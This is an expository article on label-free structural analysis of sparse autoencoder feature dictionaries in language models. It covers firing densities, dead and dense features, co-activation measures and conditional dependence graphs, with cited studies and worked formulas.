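# Structural analysis of dictionary features without labels

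## What is a feature dictionary, and what can be measured before its features are named?

A language model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers. A feature dictionary is one tool for interpreting those lists. It is a collection of directions, often many thousands, such that each list is approximately a sum of just a few of them. A training procedure finds the directions without guidance about which concepts to look for, so each has an index and a vector but no name.

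Most research on dictionaries goes on to name the features. Structural analysis postpones naming and treats the dictionary as a mathematical object. It measures how often each feature is active, which features are active together, how their directions lie relative to one another, and how the network's output changes when a feature is removed. These measurements are mostly easy to compute, but it is much harder to tell whether a pattern in them comes from the network, the text it processed, or the training procedure.

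### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At any point in the stack, the model's state for each token is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an activation. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer has an attention part that moves information between tokens and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that works on one token at a time. Both parts add their output to a shared running vector called the residual stream.

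A neuron, meaning a single number inside an MLP, often stands for more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue.

One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. If there are more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and a reading along one direction picks up a little of the others. This is tolerable as long as few features are active at once. In the smallest case, two features share a single number, which one pushes up and the other pushes down. If they are rarely active together, a positive value means the first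 and a negative value means the second, and a rule that cuts off at zero can read both. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that the error of such a rule shrinks toward zero as the two features become rarer, while every purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The survey also warns against inferring superposition from a neuron that is hard to interpret, since perpendicular feature directions can produce such neurons too if they don't line up with the neuron axes.

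### The sparse autoencoder and the transcoder

If activations are sums of a few unknown directions, finding those directions is a problem that signal processing has long known as dictionary learning or sparse coding. The usual tool for neural networks is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that compresses nothing and instead spreads each activation x over a much longer list of mostly zero entries, z, before rebuilding it:

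z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of the encoder matrix E belongs to one feature and sets how strongly that feature responds to x. Each column of the decoder matrix D belongs to one feature too, and is the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂ when it fires, that is, when its entry in z is above zero. The letters b and c stand for constant offsets. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small:

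‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left term is the reconstruction error. The right term penalizes activity by adding up the strengths of all the features, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

A dictionary's width is the number of features it has, and its L0 is the average number that fire on a token. Bricken's team collected 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and used them to train dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072. A year later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024).

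The penalty on activity also pulls every feature's strength toward zero, even when the feature should fire strongly. Several variants avoid this. TopK keeps the k largest entries of z on each token and sets the rest to zero, which fixes L0 directly and needs no penalty. BatchTopK fixes the average count across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold and zeroes anything below it.

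An SAE's encoder is deliberately simple. More powerful methods exist for recovering sparse codes, but Bricken and colleagues worried that such a method could extract features that the network itself cannot read. The argument is reasonable, though Shi and colleagues note that researchers who later adopted it did not test it empirically. Most papers call an entry in z a "feature", but the survey uses "latent" because researchers still have to establish whether the entry matches anything the network uses.

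Squared error gives weight to directions along which activations vary a lot, whether or not that variation affects what the network does. In a 2024 experiment by Braun and colleagues, which the survey recounts, an ordinary SAE had 593 features clustered around one high-variance direction. Disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the output. A dictionary trained to preserve the network's later behaviour used only two features for the same direction. Someone who studied only the first dictionary would have found a large structure that had little to do with the network's predictions.

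A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE but a different training target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a wide, sparse network to predict an MLP's output from its input, with the loss ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction. Each transcoder feature therefore approximates part of the MLP's computation, while an SAE feature describes the model's state at one place. This difference matters for tracing connections because the effect of one SAE feature on another across a real MLP changes with the input. Between two transcoder features, the direct effect is the earlier feature's strength on the current token multiplied by a fixed number, the inner product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction. Anyone with the weights can compute that number without running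 any text.

### Three kinds of raw material

A researcher can run a large body of text through the network and its dictionary and record every feature's strength on every token in a matrix Z, with a row for each token and a column for each feature. The encoder and decoder weights are a separate source of evidence, as are interventions, in which the researcher sets a feature to zero and runs the rest of the network.

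| Raw material | Statistic | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations Z | Activation density | Share of tokens on which a feature fires |
| Activations Z | L0 | Average number of nonzero entries per row |
| Activations Z | Co-activation | Entries of ZᵀZ, or a count of tokens on which both features fire |
| Weights | Similarity of directions | Inner products between decoder directions, DᵀD |
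| Weights | Virtual weight | Inner product of an earlier feature's decoder direction and a later feature's encoder direction |
| Removal of a feature | Change in loss | How much worse the network predicts the next token |
| Removal of a feature | Ablation sparsity | How widely the change spreads over the possible outputs |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, points out that the order of the dictionary's columns is arbitrary, so a feature's position in the list carries no information. Any structure has to come from relations between features or from a feature's own numbers. Some statistics summarize a whole matrix of relations in a single value. For example, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) computes the effective rank of the co-activation matrix ZᵀZ, which is low when a few combinations of features keep recurring and high when co-activation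 spreads over many combinations.

Ablation sparsity measures how few of a network's outputs change when a feature is removed, and computing it doesn't require knowing what the feature means. Gao and colleagues removed the features active on a token one at a time and recorded the change in the network's score for every word in its vocabulary, over a stretch of 16 tokens. After subtracting the median change at each position, they divided the square of the summed absolute changes by the sum of the squared changes. If n scores change by the same amount a and the rest don't change, this ratio is (na)²/(na²) = n, so it serves as an effective count of affected outputs. For dictionaries on layer 8 of the small language model GPT-2, removing a feature affected 10 to 14 percent of the outputs by this count, compared with 60 percent for removing a single coordinate of the residual stream.

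Removing a feature also helps check whether the network uses it, which Z and D cannot show. An ordinary SAE learns only from activations, so its features could in principle reflect patterns in the text that the network never uses. As Bricken and colleagues stress, training does not take the features' effects on the output into account. A feature that clearly affects the output is therefore more likely to be part of how the network works.

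### How features get their labels

The standard way to name features at scale is to have a second language model do it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a widely used open version of this method. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the network and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, then received 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and wrote a short description.

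Another prompt is used to score the description, or label. In simulation, the oldest method, a scorer model uses only the label to predict the feature's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. In detection, an easier task, the scorer decides which whole excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in an excerpt fit the label. Two methods that need less compute test whether the label makes activating text more predictable to a language model (surprisal) or whether an embedding model places the label close to that text. Intervention scoring tests whether the label fits what the network writes after the feature is altered. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with about 0.6 for simulation and detection and about 0.3 for the surprisal and embedding methods.

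Cost used to be the obvious reason not to label every feature, but it is now a weak one. Paulo and colleagues put labelling at $200 per million features, or about $3,200 for a dictionary of 16 million. Checking the labels would cost more. At their rates, detection would add around $94,000 and the most expensive form of simulation about $35 million, but a well-funded laboratory can afford the cheaper methods.

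Errors in labels are a better reason to measure features before naming them. Descriptions based on a feature's strongest examples tend to be specific but fail on its weaker activations, while descriptions based on the whole range can be too vague to be useful. Labels also generalize poorly. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested features whose labels named a topic and which fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These features missed the Serbian translation up to four times as often as they missed rewordings within a language. Karne treats that figure as an upper bound because the features were selected using English and Russian. The features also missed Serbian in Cyrillic letters up to 1.35 times as often as the same Serbian in Latin letters, a difference the selection cannot explain.

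A correct label can still fail to identify a single feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) counted only 235 different labels among 722 features annotated by human experts, and 101 of the features were labeled "plural nouns". Some of this overlap is harmless, because those 101 features come from two models and 18 layers, and the reader of a label normally knows the layer. But ten features labeled "she" were all at the same place in the network, so knowing the layer does not tell them apart. Bad labels also affect later work. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined failures of a model trained to describe features and traced 43.5 percent of them to poor automatic labels in the reference data.

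A high score is not much reassurance either. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. Most activating excerpts there had the strongest token in the middle, and a rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached 0.979 balanced accuracy without reading the label. Language models that read the label reached 0.838. The website does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from code. Under a more cautious assumption about their placement, the rule's accuracy falls to 0.880 and its lead is no longer statistically clear. The language models also showed little sign of exploiting the cue. On fresh excerpts without it, one scorer's predictions correlated 0.331 with the true activation strengths when it had the real labels and 0.013 when it had shuffled ones. The labels therefore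 did carry information, but their published scores are poor evidence of how much.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found the scores unstable, too. For simulation on the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw of example texts accounted for 59 percent of the variation in scores and the type of SAE for less than 7 percent. The ten best-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would produce. Even dictionaries of networks with random weights earn scores similar to those of trained ones, according to work that McCann cites.

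Another reason to look at structure first is that some features may remain hard to label even as labelling methods improve. To describe a feature by the texts that activate it, an explainer has to approximate whatever the network computed up to that point. Paulo and colleagues expect this to get harder as networks become more capable. They have already found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs. If a network has concepts that people lack, the explainer may have no good words for them, but the densities and angles of the corresponding features would be no harder to compute.

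### Where meaning slips back in

A statistic is label-free if someone can compute it from activations, weights or interventions without using any feature's label. Everything in the table above also passes a stricter test, which is that the analysis still works when every token is replaced with an arbitrary code number.

Much work that sounds label-free still depends on knowing what the tokens mean. In what they call blind case studies, Dunefsky and colleagues worked out what a feature does without looking at any example text. One of their techniques multiplies a feature's encoder direction by the vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary. For one feature the highest-ranking tokens were oglu, owsky, zyk, chenko and kowski, and they concluded that it fires on Polish surnames. The ranking uses only the weights, but the conclusion required a person who knows what Polish surnames look like,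 and nobody could have reached it if the tokens had been replaced with code numbers. Anthropic's study of a feature for Arabic script also combines structural evidence with outside knowledge. The feature strongly raises the scores of one small group of tokens, which is a structural fact, but Bricken and colleagues needed a detector built from the relevant blocks of Unicode characters to show that it fires mostly on Arabic text.

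The choice of text is harder to check, because it can bring meaning into a measurement that still passes the code-number test. Karne measured the share of active features that two sentences have in common, without using labels, and found 0.39 for an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase against 0.13 for unrelated pairs. Someone had already matched the sentences by meaning, and without that matching the result would not be evidence that features follow meaning across languages. The choice of an ordinary corpus also affects results. Paulo and colleagues found that 15 percent of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 9B never fired on 10 million tokens of one web collection, in excerpts of 256 tokens. The figure was 1 percent on text closer to the dictionary's own training data.

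The training corpus affects the dictionary more. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features of the network that always occur together in that text. The dictionary may well have a single entry for both.

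## What does a feature's firing rate reveal?

The simplest label-free statistic is activation density, the share of tokens on which a feature fires. Density doesn't measure how strongly the feature fires, so Gao and colleagues also compute the feature's importance, defined as its expected squared activation, E[zᵢ²] for feature i. Decoder directions in their dictionaries have length one, so deleting a feature that fires at strength z moves the reconstruction by a distance z and adds roughly z² to the squared error. Importance therefore estimates how much the average squared error would rise without the feature. It equals the density times the mean squared strength on the tokens where the feature fires. A feature that fires on one token in a thousand at strength 10 has the same importance, 0.1, as one that fires on one token in ten at strength 1.

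The densities of all the features add up to L0, because both count the nonzero entries of Z, one by column and the other by row. A dictionary with 16,384 features and an L0 of 41 therefore has a mean density of 41/16,384, or 0.25 percent. Because its densities add up to 41, at most 410 of its features can fire on 10 percent of tokens or more. In a TopK dictionary the researcher chooses both k and the number of features, so the mean density gives no information about the network, and only the spread around the mean could.

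### The shape of the distribution

Densities range over several orders of magnitude, so researchers usually plot their logarithms. Bricken and colleagues found more than one peak, with a separate group of features that fire very rarely. Gao and colleagues counted firings over 15 million tokens and saw a single peak, with log density roughly Gaussian. The logarithm of importance looked more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features from the most to the least common and fitted a Zipf curve, the kind that describes word frequencies:

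density ∝ 1 / (rank + β)^α

For dictionaries on GPT-2, α was near 1 and β was near 6.8. The fit had an R² of 0.982 overall and 0.996 between ranks 100 and 20,000.

The bell curve and the Zipf curve are more compatible than they sound. Ayonrinde fitted the Zipf curve to dictionaries that Gao's team had released. With α near 1, about ten times as many features have a density above 0.001 percent as above 0.01 percent, so a histogram of log density would climb toward the rare end and stop abruptly. But Ayonrinde found that features past rank 20,000 fire less often than the curve predicts. This turns the abrupt edge into a slope, and a histogram that slopes down on both sides can look like a bell curve. The high R² is weak evidence for a true power law, because a ranked list can only fall and many falling curves fit one closely.

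Bricken's separate group of rare features is harder to explain. The training method may be responsible, because Gao's team added a loss that retrains any feature that hasn't fired for 10 million tokens, which works against densities below about one in ten million. But the two teams also used different networks, activations and sparsity rules, so we can't identify the cause from this comparison. Estimates of such low densities are also noisy, since a feature with a density of one in ten million would fire about 1.5 times on average in Gao's sample and would often not fire at all.

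Training can also set the whole density curve. In one of Ayonrinde's designs, each feature gets a quota of tokens in every batch, and the quotas follow a Zipf curve fitted beforehand. These dictionaries preserved more of the language model's performance than TopK dictionaries at the same sparsity, and they had no dead features. Because their density curve is an input to training, it is not evidence about the language model. Bricken and colleagues found densities very useful for judging their training runs, but warned that they did not understand the distribution well enough to treat it as a clear measure of progress.

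### Why some features never fire

A dead feature fires on no token in a large sample. It usually stays dead, because a feature that never fires receives no gradient on its encoder weights, so training can't correct them. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 percent of features die without countermeasures, and they cite an Anthropic dictionary in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive.

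Researchers usually address dead features during training. Bricken's team periodically reset them to match activations that the dictionary reconstructed poorly. Gao's team initialized each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction and added a loss called AuxK, which trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones fail to capture. In their 16-million-feature dictionary, only 7 percent of features were dead.

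These remedies do not work everywhere. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained the same autoencoder with the same settings on several kinds of network. Almost none of its features were dead on GPT-2, but 72 percent were on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Within one protein model, ESM3, the share of dead features ranged from about 20 to 80 percent depending on the layer. Because the autoencoder was the same each time, the differences had to come from the activations.

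The cause turned out to be a large constant offset. In the worst layers, a few coordinates of the activation vector have nearly the same large value on every token. Let μ be the average activation and w a feature's encoder direction, which starts out random. Before training, the feature's response to an input x is

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The left-hand term of the sum is the same for every input, and only the right-hand term depends on the input. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a feature has a weight of −0.01 on that coordinate, the coordinate adds about −10 to its response on every input. The other coordinates move the response by only about 1 in either direction, so it never rises above zero and the feature never fires. With a weight of +0.01, the coordinate adds about +10 instead, and the feature fires on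 every input.

Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the offset as γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ holds the standard deviation of each coordinate. Across randomly initialised features, the constant term follows a roughly normal distribution whose spread is γ times the spread of the varying term. The most extreme of 100,000 normal draws lies about 4.26 standard deviations from the mean. A feature is therefore dead if its constant term is more than 4.26 of the varying term's standard deviations below zero, which gives

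share dead = Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ(a) is the share of a standard normal distribution below a. At γ = 1 this is about one feature in 100,000, at γ = 5 it is 20 percent, and for very large γ it approaches half.

TopK increases the share of dead features, since a feature has to be among the k largest responses as well as above zero. This adds a constant inside Φ, equal to 2.42 for 8,192 features with k = 64. For AlphaFold3, where γ is about 15, the formula then predicts that 98 percent of features are dead, the same share that Simon and colleagues observed before training. For ESM3's middle layer, where γ is near 8, it predicts 97 percent, but the observed share was 83 percent. The derivation assumes normally distributed responses, and where activations have heavier tails, an occasional extreme input activates a feature that the formula counts as dead. Over 454 combinations of model and layer,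 γ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of features that never reached the top k and 0.82 with the share that never got above zero.

Training revives some of these dead features. In experiments on synthetic data, features that were dead only because others outranked them recovered within about 200,000 steps, as the features above them shrank. Features stuck below zero recovered only when the autoencoder's bias vector b moved toward μ and cancelled the offset. With γ at 30 or more, 75 to 90 percent of features were still dead after 2 million steps. AuxK did not make b move faster. Setting b to the center of the activations before training reduced the share of features dead at initialisation from 98 percent to under 5 percent on AlphaFold3 and from 83 percent to nearly zero on ESM3.

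The one exception was the genomic model Evo1, where 73 percent of features were still dead at initialisation after centering. Four of its 4,096 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much activations vary along them, hold 99 percent of the variance, so only features that point along those four directions reach the top k. Rescaling the components to equal variance reduced the dead share to zero.

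The number of dead features is thus a poor guide to how many concepts a network has. A centered dictionary of 2,048 features on ESM3 matched 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentered one of 8,192 features matched 73. This comparison needs annotated proteins, so it is not label-free. The number of dead features does reflect the offset and the concentration of variance, but a researcher can measure both from the activations without training a dictionary.

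### Features that fire all the time

An offset that silences features pointing away from the mean also makes features pointing toward the mean fire on nearly every token. This is one reason to be suspicious of dense features, which researchers commonly define as those that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to find features that fire rarely, but most dictionaries contain some that fire on 10 to 50 percent of tokens, and it was unclear whether these reflected the network or were artifacts of training.

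Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether the training procedure produces dense features whatever data it is given. They trained TopK dictionaries with 16,384 and 32,768 features on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They then removed the part of every activation that lies in the space spanned by the dense features, and trained a new dictionary on what remained. The new dictionary had almost no dense features. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of non-dense features, dense features appeared as before. Longer training didn't get rid of dense features, as their number settled within about the first 100,000 steps.

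This is good evidence that dense features come from a particular part of the activations. It is weaker evidence that the network uses that part, because removing a constant offset would also eliminate the always-on features. The control also matched the number of features removed but not the variance along their directions. One pair of dense features lines up with the first principal component, but the rest have little of their length in the top five components, so most of them do not simply rebuild the directions of greatest variance. Some dense features, however, point along the autoencoder's bias vector. Training pushes that vector toward the mean, so an offset may well explain those features.

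The geometry of dense features is unusual too. Many come in antipodal pairs, two features with nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues score each feature i by

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where e and d are the encoder and decoder directions. The score is close to 1 when some other feature is nearly opposite in both. Two near-duplicates would also score close to 1, but none turned up. Most features with a density above 30 percent scored above 0.9, and the pattern held for GPT-2 and Gemma and for both TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries. A natural explanation is that a feature's strength cannot be negative, so a dictionary needs two features to cover a quantity that varies in both directions along a line.

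Gao and colleagues had already noticed opposing pairs among the densest features of GPT-2 but interpreted them differently. The less dense member of each pair looked meaningless to them, and they guessed that it results from a failure of optimisation and cancels spurious firings of the other. The angles fit both interpretations, but if one feature cancels the other, the two should fire together, whereas features for opposite ends of a line should fire at different times. In several of the Gemma pairs, the active feature often changes when the topic of the text changes, which supports the opposite-ends interpretation for those pairs at least.

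Interventions give the best evidence that the network uses some dense features. A language model's last step multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Some directions in the residual stream hardly affect those scores. Sun and colleagues took the ten that affect them least and looked for features with more than a fifth of their encoder direction in the space those ten span. Few features qualified, but three quarters of those were dense, and these dense features made up 40 percent of all dense features in the layer. Deleting some of these directions changed the entropy of the model's predictions, or how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, far more than deleting randomly chosen features did. The change shrank when they froze the step that rescales the residual stream before the output. The network therefore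 seems to use at least some of these directions to adjust its confidence, although others had a negligible effect.

None of this evidence depends on what any token means. Sun and colleagues also sorted dense features into classes, only some of which depend on meaning.

| Class | Test for membership | Knowledge of tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the text | Rank correlation above 0.4 with distance from the first token | None |
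| Position in a sentence or paragraph | The same, with distance from the last period or line break | Which tokens are periods and line breaks |
| Weak output directions | More than 0.2 of the encoder direction in the ten weakest | None |
| Principal component | Cosine above 0.75 with the first component | None |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 most raised or most lowered tokens share a first character | Spelling |
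| Meaningful words | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs predict firing, with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) | Parts of speech |
| Context-binding | Amplifying a feature shifts the generated text as expected in over 75 percent of cases | What the text is about |

Context-binding features are the oddest class, because they may have no fixed meaning to put in a label. One pair from layer 12 seemed to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test such pairs, the researchers amplified one feature while the model wrote a continuation, and a language model judged which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For the strongest pairs, the judge was undecided in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues concede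 that such features could instead stand for general properties that are hard to put into words. All the classes together cover less than half of the dense features.

### Does density predict importance or interpretability?

Density is one factor in importance, so the two are related, but they can differ widely. Density counts weak, unspecific firings the same as strong ones. For example, one of the densest features in Gao's GPT-2 dictionaries fires on about 30 percent of tokens, but fires strongly only on the first token of each text. The texts were 64 tokens long, so the strong firings make up less than 2 percent of tokens, and Gao and colleagues suspect that the rest are interference. Similarly, only 25 percent of the tokens that barely activate the Arabic-script feature in Bricken and colleagues are Arabic, compared with 98 percent of those that activate it above a strength of 5.

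Like squared error, importance has the weakness of counting variation that doesn't affect the network's predictions. According to earlier work that Sun and colleagues cite, directions that barely affect token scores account for a substantial part of the residual stream's length. A feature that reconstructs these directions can therefore have high importance but little direct effect on the next token.

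Evidence on whether firing rate indicates interpretability is thin and partly contradictory. Gao's team found that GPT-2 dictionaries contain many dense features when k reaches 512, close to the 768 dimensions of the activations, and their impression was that these features were noticeably less interpretable. Deleting them also had less sparse effects on the output. Yet an automatic method that describes features as short token patterns did well on one such dictionary, with only 2,048 features. A high score can reflect density alone, because when a feature fires almost everywhere, predicting that it fires is usually correct.

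For rarely firing features, there is one indirect result, from MAIRA-2, a specialised model that writes reports on chest X-rays. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on this model, with an average of 256 active per token, a mean density of 1.6 percent. They used a language model to label the features and scored the labels by detection. The F1 score combines the share of predicted firings that are real with the share of real firings that were predicted. Only 288 features, or 1.8 percent, scored above 0.75, and 46 percent scored below 0.5, the level of random guessing on a balanced test.

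Bouzid and colleagues could not find the 100 activating examples they wanted for some features, so those tests had too few positive cases. They saw no correlation between this shortage and F1. Since the shortage mostly affects features that fire rarely, the result suggests that rarity did not make features harder to label. However, it is not a direct comparison of density with interpretability, and it does not cover dense features. F1 also depends on the proportion of positive cases in a test, which could hide a real difference. The labelling model received only text, while MAIRA-2 also takes in the X-rays, so some low scores may come from features whose pattern is in the images.

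## What can be learned from which features fire together?

Activation density is measured for each feature separately, while co-activation measures how often two features fire on the same token or in the same stretch of text. A researcher can learn little about the network from total co-activation, for the same reason as with mean density. When 64 features fire on a token, 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs fire together, whatever the features are. Only the way co-activation is distributed across pairs can be informative, and interpreting it requires knowing how often each pair would fire together by chance.

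### Measuring co-activation

Suppose that, in a sample of 10,000 tokens, feature A fires on 100, feature B on 50, and both on 40. A two-by-two table holds everything these counts say about the pair:

| | B fires | B is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fires | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| A is silent | 10 | 9,890 | 9,900 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Let N be the number of tokens, n_A and n_B the two features' totals, and n_AB the number of tokens on which both fire. Most studies use one of four measures:

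P(A|B) = n_AB / n_B

Jaccard = n_AB / (n_A + n_B − n_AB)

φ = (N·n_AB − n_A·n_B) / √(n_A·n_B·(N − n_A)·(N − n_B))

PMI = log₂(N·n_AB / (n_A·n_B))

The conditional probability P(A|B) is the share of B's tokens on which A also fires. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens where both fire divided by the number where at least one does. Phi (φ) is the standard correlation coefficient applied to ones and zeros. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the log of the ratio between the number of tokens where both fire and the number expected if A and B were independent. If the expected number is 0.5 and they fire together on 40 tokens, the ratio is 80 and the PMI is log₂ 80, or about 6.3.

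Now add a common feature C, which fires on 5,000 tokens, including 45 of B's 50.

| Measure | A with B | C with B |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability, given B | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Jaccard | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Phi | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| PMI | 6.3 | 0.8 |

Conditional probability makes C look more closely tied to B than A is, but C fires on half of all tokens, so it would fire on about 25 of B's tokens by chance. A high conditional probability means little unless it is compared with the feature's density, because the dense features described above will have a high conditional probability given almost any other feature.

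C and B are probably related despite their low phi. They fire together on 45 tokens where chance predicts 25, which would be an excess of more than five standard deviations if tokens were independent draws. Even if C fired on all 50 of B's tokens, phi would be only 0.07, because C also fires on thousands of tokens where B does not. Phi and Jaccard are therefore bad at detecting a broad feature that covers a narrow one. PMI, in contrast, favors rare features. Two features that fire on two tokens each and fire together once get a PMI of 11.3, far above that of A and B, based on a single shared token.

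In a 2024 study of co-activation in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom chose Jaccard similarity partly because a few features fired on very many tokens. For GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 to 49,152 features trained on the same layer, they also compared each pair's rate of co-activation with the product of the two features' densities, which is the rate expected if the features fired independently. The observed rates were more spread out than independence predicts. Many pairs fired together much less often than chance and some more often, though wider dictionaries had fewer pairs above chance.

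To find groups, they removed weak links until the largest connected group had at most 200 features. Most features ended up alone, and the remaining groups shrank as the dictionary grew. The shrinkage is harder to interpret because the cutoff that meets the size limit can differ between dictionaries, so a group in one may include weaker links than a group in another.

### The choice of window and corpus

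Clarke and colleagues counted two features as firing together only if they fired on the same token. This rule would miss a pair such as a feature for opening brackets and one for closing brackets, which plainly belong together but would never fire on the same token. Counting by passage would catch such pairs, but it also makes rare features common. If A's firings were scattered at random, A would fire somewhere in 63 percent of passages of 100 tokens, B in 39 percent, and C in practically all of them. Real firings come in bursts, which reduces the effect, but much of the dictionary still starts to behave like C. The sample also shrinks from 10,000 tokens to 100 passages.

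Same-token counts have a different problem. The features active on a token together reconstruct one vector, so the training method influences which of them fire together. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of dictionary on the same image embeddings, which are vectors that a network called CLIP computes to summarize whole pictures. One kind used matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time, each to reconstruct what the earlier ones left over. It gave the best reconstructions, with 6 percent of the variance unexplained against 11 percent for an ordinary TopK dictionary. Yet its co-activation graph was empty, while the graph for the TopK dictionary contained about 2,100 of its 6,144 features. Both dictionaries were trained on the same embeddings, so the difference came from the method.

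The corpus matters at least as much. In Gemma, Clarke and colleagues found strong co-activation on the special token that marks the beginning of a text, and had to leave such tokens out to get usable groups. Topics cause a subtler version of the problem. For example, two features might fire only in texts on one topic, independently of each other within that topic and with densities p and q there. If the topic makes up 1 percent of the corpus, their overall densities are p/100 and q/100, so they would fire together on pq/10,000 of tokens if they were independent across the whole corpus. They fire together on pq/100, which is 100 times as often. Their PMI is 6.6, higher than that of A and B in the example above. It would be zero on a corpus devoted entirely to that topic.

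### Direct and indirect dependence

The two topic features depend on each other only indirectly. Each one is evidence about the topic, and once the topic is known, neither helps to predict the other. To separate such pairs from directly related ones, statisticians hold other variables fixed. With a single third feature T, the partial correlation of U and V is

r(U,V given T) = (r_UV − r_UT·r_VT) / √((1 − r_UT²)(1 − r_VT²))

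If U and V both correlate 0.6 with T and 0.36 with each other, the numerator of their partial correlation given T is 0.36 − 0.36 = 0, and T accounts for their whole correlation. If they instead correlate 0.5 with each other, a partial correlation of 0.22 remains.

A dictionary of 131,072 features has 8.6 billion pairs, and each pair has more than 131,000 other features to hold fixed. A standard shortcut comes from *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (2006). It takes one feature at a time and predicts its strength from the strengths of the others, by choosing coefficients β that minimize

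‖zᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼzⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ|βⱼ|

where zᵢ lists feature i's strengths over the sample. The penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and the features whose coefficients survive become i's neighbors in a graph. This procedure, nodewise LASSO, recovers the true graph as the data grow, provided that the variables are Gaussian and the graph is sparse.

*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* (ICML 2026) applies the idea to Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for the Gemma models. The procedure screens for candidate neighbors based on where features are active, runs nodewise LASSO on the candidates, and then uses resampling to calibrate the links against a null model. The resulting graphs were sparse, stable under resampling, and modular, meaning that the features fell into groups with many links within groups and few between them. Neither the angles between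 decoder directions nor the raw correlations explained the graphs well.

The researchers built separate graphs on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and WMDP-bio, a collection about hazardous biology. Some of the structure appeared in both graphs and some in only one. The graph therefore depends on the corpus as well as the dictionary, and a link found in only one corpus may reflect that corpus's subject matter. Building the graphs requires no labels, but the finding that many neighborhoods link features with related meanings depends on knowing what the features mean.

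The poor match with decoder angles is compatible with the finding in *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) that features that fire together form "lobes" and lie closer together in space than expected by chance. A broad group of features can occupy one region even if the links between individual features in it don't match the angles.

What counts as stable here depends heavily on the standard. *preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, an online report on a very similar method that screens by correlation instead, gives counts for a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 131,000 features on Gemma 2 27B. The procedure ran on 30 random samples of web text. Each run had a matching null run that shuffled every feature's activations separately, which breaks all relations between features.

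| Runs in which a link appeared | Links found | Links expected from shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
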